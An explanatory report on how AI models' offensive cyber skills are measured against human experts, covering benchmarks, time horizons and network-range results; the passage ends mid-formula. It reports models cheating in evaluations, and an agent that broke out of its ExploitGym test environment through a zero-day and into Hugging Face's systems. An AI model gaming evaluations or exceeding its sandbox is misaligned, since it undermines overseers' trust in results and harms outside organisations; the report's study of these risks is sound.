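# Offensive Cyber Capability of AI Models Below Expert Human Level, and Its Aggregate Risk

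## What do "vulnerability", "exploit" and "expert level" mean?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into computer systems, or make them misbehave, without their owners' permission. People usually need years to learn it. Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now have a good deal of it. They can read a program's code, notice a mistake, write a second program that takes advantage of it, and run that program to see whether it works. Their skill varies widely by model and task. The strongest models of late 2026 pass most exercises that specialists rate as expert work, while cheaper models, including some that anyone can download, are months behind. Models less skilled than the best human specialists can still do harm, because many attacks have never required that level of skill. How much harm they do depends on how many people use them for attacks, how often,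 and whether defenders get to the same flaws first.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In an invented example, a small firm sells appointment software to 3,000 dental clinics, whose patients log in to see their bookings. The program checks that a visitor has logged in, but one page doesn't check that the record it shows belongs to that visitor. This omission is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The flaw is also a zero-day until the firm fixes it, whether or not the firm knows about it. The name refers to the number of days the makers have had to deal with the flaw.

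Discovery is when somebody reads the code and suspects that the page has a flaw. The finder still has to confirm the suspicion, and many suspicions fail this check. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, gives the usual reasons in its description of *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark that uses real phones, databases and other software. The faulty code may not run in the system as its owner has set it up, an outsider's input may never reach it, or the flaw may give an attacker nothing useful.

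An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses the vulnerability to gain some unauthorised effect. Here, it would copy out other patients' records. A working exploit may give an attacker only part of what they need. In one test from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model found a previously unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages, and built a working exploit for it. However, the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the machine. With the sandbox on, an attacker would need another flaw to escape it.

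An honest finder reports the flaw to the firm and keeps the details quiet while the firm writes a patch. The flaw may also get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each clinic remains vulnerable until it installs the patch, which one clinic might do the same night and another might put off for four months. During that delay the exploit still works, and anyone who studies the patch can see where the mistake was. Attackers who use known flaws need less skill than those who hunt for zero-days, because someone else has already found the flaws.

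The work in this story takes four different skills, and a different person could have done each part. Finding the flaw takes patient reading and an eye for what the programmer took for granted. Exploiting it means building a working attack, often against defences designed to make it fail. Running a whole intrusion means getting into a clinic's network, working out what is there, reaching the machine that holds the billing data and staying unnoticed throughout. It may involve no new vulnerability if the intruder has a stolen password. Repairing the flaw means closing the hole while leaving everything else working. For example, a patch that showed each record only to its own patient would lock out the receptionists.

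Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scheme for scoring how hard an attack exercise is, divides the attacking side further into six capabilities: finding flaws, exploiting them, reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Scores normally run from 0 to 10 and measure difficulty for humans. A newcomer to security research can manage any exercise scoring up to 3.9, while exercises scoring 7 or higher require an expert.

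Irregular tried the scheme on a ten-step scenario that imitates APT29, a hacking group that analysts widely attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest single step scored 3.4, but the whole scenario scored 5.4 because the steps add up and someone has to plan how they fit together. A newcomer could therefore do each step on its own. However, the scenario uses only publicly known methods, which presumably don't include the group's hardest work.

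### How testers pose the problem

Most tests of AI models use exercises. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained exercise in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is easy because the solver either recovers the flag or does not. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack must go through many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, built one called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

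In these tests the model works as an agent, which means it uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps without a person directing each one. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the scaffold. Testers also set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt and serves as a proxy for computing cost. Tokens are fragments of words, and four tokens make about three words. AISI's usual cap for a short task is 2.5 million tokens, or a little under two million words, and its range tests have allowed 100 million tokens.

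These choices change the result. AISI and Irregular found in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its best scaffold matched the success rate of an unimproved one using about 13% of the tokens. A failed test therefore means that the model did not manage the task with that set-up and budget. Someone with a larger budget or a better scaffold might get a different result.

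Testers also summarise a model's skill as a time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success with a 2.5-million-token cap.

### Who counts as an expert

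AISI grades its short tasks by the person who could typically solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four levels:

- **Technical non-expert:** someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst.
- **Apprentice:** roughly one to three years' experience in cybersecurity.
- **Practitioner:** three to ten years.
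- **Expert:** ten years or more.

The boundaries between levels are approximate. In its earlier *Trends Report*, AISI described apprentice level as less than one year of experience. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time are expert level, so solving two more or two fewer of them would change a model's expert score by 25 percentage points.

Years of experience describe a person's skill. Attackers also differ in money, staff and time, and for those many analysts use a scale from the American research organisation RAND, which introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. OC stands for "operational capacity". RAND reprinted the definitions in a later study:

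| Category | The operation is at most comparable to | Budget, up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; wholly untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also disgruntled insiders |
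| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each category includes the capabilities of those above it in the table, and RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum. The categories do not correspond to AISI's levels. A specialist with fifteen years' experience who works alone for a few weeks on a small budget is closer to OC2 than to OC4, because the higher-numbered categories also require colleagues, infrastructure and, for states, legal cover. For the same reason, access to a model that passes expert exercises does not give a hobbyist the capabilities of an intelligence agency.

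### Why "below expert level" is not one line

Models don't acquire skills in the order people do, so we can't mark a point on AISI's ladder and call everything under it "below expert level". AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. For example, on FrontierCyber, which has no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of the challenges that Irregular had graded Easy, did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones, and solved none in the top grade, Elite. Some of this unevenness may come from the grading. Irregular has to predict how hard a challenge will be before any model attempts it, without a known solution, and its predictions can be wrong.

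"Expert" is too low a bar for hardened targets, which are systems whose makers have put great effort into withstanding attack. "Elite" better describes the few people who can break the best-defended ones. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. But in OpenAI's own assessment, which human specialists led, the model built working exploit chains against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The two firms ran different tests and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". AISI's evidence falls between these two results. Its hardest range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

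For the strongest models of late 2026, "below expert level" is accurate only for some easy tasks that they fail for no clear reason, and perhaps in comparison with elite experts, where the evidence conflicts. It better describes many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can therefore strip out the safeguards, and the developer can never recall the model. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, stalled around step 11 of the 32 in "The Last Ones". But the phrase is becoming less accurate for open-weight models too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, open to download since November, performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three better-defended ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

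### Peak capability and aggregate effect

A capability can matter because it does something no one could do before, or because it makes ordinary work cheap and plentiful. A model that broke into a phone no human team had managed to break into would matter in the first way, even if only one government ever used it. In the dental clinic example, suppose a model does no more than a competent criminal could do to one clinic in an afternoon. No criminal has 3,000 afternoons to spare, but if the model can do the same job 3,000 times for a few dollars each, the total harm can be large even though each break-in is technically ordinary.

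Expert-level tests mostly measure the hardest thing a model can do. Aggregate risk is the expected harm summed over all attackers, attempts and victims. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate it from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. As an invented example, suppose 500 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The total harm is $5 million a year. If cheap AI help tripled the number of attackers and doubled the attempts each one makes, the total would rise to $30 million, even with no change in the success rate or the attackers' skill.

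Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI help and what the same attacker achieves without it. Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims). A model well below expert level can give all three to someone who starts with very little capability.

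RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* shows how fast that can happen. In RAND's study with human participants, most novices failed the harder capture-the-flag tasks...

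## How is a model's skill compared with an expert's on set tasks?

Testers usually record how long a task takes a human expert, but for a model they record how often it succeeds, because a model can attempt the same task many times and get different results. A time horizon combines these measurements. It is the length of the longest tasks the model can usually finish, where a task's length is the time an expert takes to do it.

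### From timed experts to a time horizon

AISI calculates its horizons from a suite of capture-the-flag tasks that require skills such as attacking web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. Experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks, and for the rest, experts estimated how long the work would take.

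The model then attempts every task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It tends to succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, but the results are scattered. AISI fits a smooth curve to them and finds the task length at which the curve falls to an 80% success rate.

The usual curve is a logistic one, which METR, a research non-profit, uses for software engineering tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the formula in logarithms. Rearranged, it is:

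p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with an h of two hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β). In the example, that is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a steeper curve of β = 2, the 80% horizon would be one hour. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate, because two testers who use different rates can publish very different numbers for the same model.

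Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes means that the model is expected to succeed in 80% of attempts at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes. This applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite. The 80% is an average across tasks, so the model may fail some 16-minute tasks on every attempt and pass others every time.

Nobody timed an expert on most of the tasks, so their lengths are experts' estimates, which may be wrong. If every estimate were double the true time, every model's horizon would be doubled too, but the rate of growth from one model to the next would still be correct. An error that grew with the length of the task would also distort the growth rate. This kind of error is harder to rule out because AISI has only a few timed results for its six longest tasks.

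Even measured times can mislead if the people timed are not typical experts. An early estimate by Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied heavily on "first blood" times from hacking competitions, which record how long the fastest team took to solve each task. A typical expert would have needed longer, so these times understate both the length of each task and the model's horizon. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed that it might be a large part of why these horizons were so far below METR's for software engineering.

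### How fast the horizon has grown

Once a tester has horizons for several generations of models, the next step is to fit a growth curve to the best model at each date. The usual form is exponential:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In this formula, t is calendar time, h₀ is the starting horizon, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

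The difference between the two estimates is small at first and then very large. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 minutes | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 39 minutes | 94 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic. AISI warns that its curve fits past results imperfectly and does not predict future ones. The curve also rests on few models. Leaving out any one of them moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the one-year figure between 84 and 122 minutes.

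Other groups have found similar but not identical rates, and all the recent studies put the doubling time at well under a year. AISI calculates that METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, studied hacking tasks with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimated that the best models of early 2026 succeed half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. AISI's estimate uses a different success rate, so the two are not directly comparable.

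Two models then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5. On the faster trend, a model that started at 16 minutes would have reached about 39 minutes in that time. Mythos Preview instead solved the suite's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. It did so on every attempt and within the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

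The two models did so well that the data put no firm upper limit on either one's time horizon. A logistic curve needs failures on long tasks to show where success starts to fall, and the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all hacking tasks that take an expert a working day would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing six picked at random. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could do a large share of day-long tasks of this kind, but weak evidence that it could do nearly all of them.

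### What a larger token budget does to one attempt

AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon, and because a fixed cap lets it compare new models with old ones. As a result, the published horizons understate what the models can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how much a model's time horizon grows with its token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. At the mid-2026 frontier, the same increase took the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is longer than any task in the suite in May, so it must be an extrapolation.

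The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview passing all six long tasks at the same budget. The figure may come from the fitted trend line, which smooths over several models. Failures on shorter tasks would also lower a model's curve, even if it passed every long one.

Extra tokens help because an agent can try an approach, see it fail, and try another. The gain per token shrinks as the budget grows, though. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. The next five points would need a budget of 100 million tokens, and the five after that 200 million.

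Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks, using the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The tokens needed rose roughly as a power of the expert's time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes an expert ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine where the horizon falls.

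Older models gained less from larger budgets. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes, and stopped making progress early. AISI and Irregular found that since about November 2025, the leading models have been able to use 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively. The testers gave these models a tool that condenses the earlier part of a long attempt so that the model can still use it. Some of the gain may come from that tool, and AISI says it cannot exactly separate the tool's effect from the models' own improvement.

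Newer models benefit more from a larger token budget, so a cap on tokens lowers the measured rate of improvement as well as the measured skill. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's growth curve was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The same increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, but this is a rough estimate because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. Capped tests are still useful for ranking models against each other, but they are a poor guide to what a determined user could get from one of them.

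That user would not need much money, since at the 50-million-token limit AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. A later section covers whether many cheap attempts can make up for a lack of skill.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers show how success changes with the compute budget instead of publishing single scores. A curve that is still rising when the test stops gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or the test's rules may be restricting it. Extra compute tends to help with hacking, since an agent can run an exploit and see whether it works. AISI found that every model levelled off early on a set of health questions, where the agent gets no such feedback.

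### Pass rates on expert-level tasks

A pass rate is a simpler measure because it requires no curve-fitting. AISI's full suite has 95 tasks in four levels of difficulty. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, which include attacks on encryption, memory-handling flaws, and malware designed to hide what it does. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

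About a year later, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to AISI results reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. On the practitioner tasks, one level down, GPT-5.5 scored 99%. The leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks can no longer be used to compare them.

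The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. All four expert scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move a score, would then be about 4.5 percentage points if every attempt were independent, and nearly 10 points if the five attempts at a task always succeeded or failed together. It is probably between those two figures. In April AISI scored Mythos Preview at 73%, and a difference of that size between two reports is unsurprising.

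The 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since both models faced the same tasks. But across the suites that AISI studied, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

The token cap matters less here, because AISI allows up to 50 million tokens on practitioner and expert tasks. A score of 71% does not mean that a model is 71% as good as an expert, because few individuals would have the breadth that the whole set demands. A human specialist in encryption, for example, might well fail the tasks on disguised malware. On the other hand, each task tests a skill in isolation, and a real intrusion requires an attacker to combine many skills.

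### Attacks on whole networks

Cyber ranges test that combination. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step range that would take an expert about 20 hours, the agent starts inside a company's network with no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, collect login details and work its way across four sections of the network to a protected database. A second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and imitates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI has since built a series of harder ranges, and the hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The first models to complete each of these three were:

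| Range | Defences | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route in | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, and a later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | No active defenders | Later version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in the next. The reported count for GPT-5.5 also varies. The Decoder, citing AISI's first account, reported two completions, and AISI later reported three.

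The number of steps completed is a more sensitive measure, because it gives credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in its first test, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance on the ranges rose with token budget, as it did on the short tasks, and showed no sign of levelling off. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

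In the first failures on "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could attack the equipment itself.

The bigger problem with both early ranges is that neither people nor software defended them. In April AISI rightly concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

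The Zero Energy range addresses part of this objection. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range has separate sections for corporate, management and research work, and its machines run software that automatically detects and blocks suspicious activity. The agents were told to gain control of the research section but not how to do it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had meant the range to stay difficult for some time, but two models beat it the first time it was used.

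The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although more time or tokens might have helped it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is relevant to the comparison with experts because inventing a method is a different skill from applying a known one.

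Zero Energy still has no active defenders. Its protective software runs automatically, but no person or AI system investigates the alerts or tries to throw the intruder out. Zorz lists other ways in which the range was easier than intended or unlike a real company:

- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
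- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and no real users.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had planned.

The mistake matters most because, as Thesis9 notes, the models in effect began as attackers who already had a foothold, although they still had no passwords. So the result is stronger evidence about moving through a hardened network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

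AISI also ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the runs measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. The five months it took to build the range don't indicate how long a human attacker would need to complete it, although some news coverage compared that figure with the model's fastest run of a little over five hours.

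RAND argues that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler settings no longer challenge the models. Such tests are expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that beat a small firm's security staff might not get past a bank's. Until testers publish such results, range scores cannot show how well a model avoids detection, which is a large part of what experienced intruders do.

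### Cheating in the tests

A model's score also overstates its skill when the model reaches the flag by a route the rules forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using an unintended shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI used another AI model to search the records of its hacking tests for cheating, and found attempts by all five models it examined.

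The share of attempts in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The figure was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the reported scores. If every attempt the monitor found in GPT-5.5's runs had produced an undeserved pass, the model's score over the whole set of tests would be 11.4 points too high. Its expert-level score could be further off if it cheated mostly on the hardest tasks, where honest methods fail most often.

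Cheating probably does not explain the rise in scores. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat. Mythos Preview cheated least of the five models and was near the top on expert tasks, while GPT-5.4 cheated most and scored 16 points lower.

Other testers have also found models cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old test records for cheating after finding that agents had used their tools to cheat. Cheating affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol more than AISI's, and AISI cites METR's evaluation as a case where cheating significantly affected the results. Checking for cheating by hand takes time, which testers may not have if developers release models faster.

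## How do models do on real software, and against working professionals?

Whoever writes a capture-the-flag task plants a flaw and knows at least one way to exploit it, so a solver who gets stuck can be sure there is still something to find. In real software, such as a browser or a database, nobody knows how many flaws remain. A researcher may spend three weeks on a coding mistake that looks exploitable but turns out to be harmless, so part of the skill is deciding when to give up.

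Models can score much lower on real software than on well-defined exercises. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a set of such exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, and the model succeeded on every attempt. It solved 38% of the challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real products.

Most other tests on real software fall between these two because they use flaws that somebody has already found and reported. They differ mainly in how much of that person's work the model receives.

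### Tests that use known flaws

CyberGym has 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the model receives the project's code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it, but doesn't have to write an exploit. This is roughly what a developer does to reproduce a bug from a report.

When *CyberGym* (2025) appeared, the best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded about 20% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to a forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview*. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 omitted CyberGym because scores were too close to the maximum. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), uses 920 vulnerabilities and tests whether a model can find a flaw, trigger it and repair it.

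*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the model the code, a description of the flaw, an input that already triggers it, and a running copy of the target. The model must turn these into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have, and prove it by retrieving a flag it could not otherwise reach. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs and 185 involve V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The other 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine.

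To pass a task, a model must retrieve the flag by exploiting the flaw it was given. An AI judge reads the record of the attempt to check this, because real software often has other flaws that are easier to exploit. With a two-hour limit, one attempt per task and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 120 and GPT-5.4 passed 54. No other model passed more than 15.

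Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had passed. One defence places a program's data at addresses an attacker can't predict. The number of tasks passed fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview, from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5, from 54 to 3 for GPT-5.4, and to zero for every other model. The lower figures are the better guide to real attacks because these defences are widely used.

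A score of 157 out of 898 is hard to judge because nobody knows how many of the flaws are exploitable. Wang and colleagues do not have a complete solution for every task. All their runs combined, including some with a six-hour limit, solved 239 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only seven, against 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable, which may have been correct in some cases.

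The rule about using the intended flaw also affects the comparison between the top two models. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, 90 of them through a different flaw from the one it received. Mythos Preview retrieved 226, 69 of them through a different flaw. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, and by total flags retrieved the two models were much closer than their official scores suggest. When a model used a different flaw, it had usually found a more useful one near the original. More rarely, it rejected the original flaw as useless and searched elsewhere in the program.

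In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on the ExploitGym benchmark without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited a zero-day in the software through which the test environment downloaded packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had planted the flaw, so the incident is direct evidence of skill against real systems, although we can't tell from one case how often a model would succeed.

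Scores on ExploitGym have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview's 157 passes come to 17%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the benchmark now has 869 tasks and Anthropic runs it with a six-hour limit as well as a two-hour one. In Anthropic's runs, the model under test also judges its own exploits.

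OpenAI also tested exploit-writing on flaws from June to August 2026, to reduce the chance that they were in the models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of it.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models find and exploit flaws in the same software. It uses 40 flaws from 25 systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a bug bounty, a payment from an organisation to outsiders who report flaws to it, of between $10 and $30,485. One flaw resembles the one in the dental software. A user could delete another organisation's project because the program never checked who owned it.

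In the finding task, the model receives the code, a running copy of the system and any logins it needs, but no hints about the flaw. It must submit an exploit that works on the current version but fails once one of the known flaws is repaired. This shows which flaw the exploit relies on, but a model may get no credit for finding a real flaw that is not among the known ones. In the exploiting task, the model receives the details of one flaw and a specific result to achieve. The later comparison of attackers and defenders covers a third task, repair.

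With three attempts at each task, the best agent at finding flaws succeeded on 5 of the 40, and the best agent at exploiting them succeeded on 27. The five were worth $3,720 in total. These scores date from May 2025 and the models are now several generations old, so today's models would probably do much better at both finding and exploiting flaws.

### FrontierCyber: no known answer

In FrontierCyber, Irregular gives the model a real product and a goal that a test can verify, such as changing a message on a phone. Without further help, the model has to work out whether and how it can reach that goal. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, but others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up.

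Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Sol's success rate was almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty had little to do with what Sol could solve. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was more than four times Sol's on Easy challenges and roughly twice Sol's on Medium and Hard ones.

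The Elite result rests on only seven challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A model that could solve a third of all such challenges would still have about a 6% chance of failing all seven if they were picked at random. The result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can't reliably break elite targets. It doesn't rule out occasional success, so it is compatible with OpenAI's report that the model broke some hardened systems in tests by human specialists.

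GPT-6 Astra found a serious flaw in a widely used open-source database. Anyone with network access to the server could use it to run commands there, and it affected several lines of the product, including the latest release. The model also found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission to read text messages could change or delete them. This flaw is less dangerous because an attacker would first have to get an app onto the phone. Irregular is reporting all the new flaws to the makers.

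Irregular also tested longer operations, in which a model must plan an attack, carry it out and recover from setbacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On exercises in avoiding detection, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so a model that has become much better at breaking in may be no better at staying unnoticed.

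### Ten professionals and an AI agent on one network

None of these benchmarks tests people on the same tasks as the models. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recruited ten professionals to carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and real users. The researchers paid each professional $2,000, provided a student-level account, and asked for at least ten hours of work.

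The researchers also tested six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built, on the same network. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the work and starts other agents to investigate whatever looks promising, with up to eight running at once. A separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran one version entirely on GPT-5 and another on a mixture of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

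The score added up two numbers for each valid finding:

S = Σ (Cᵢ + Wᵢ)

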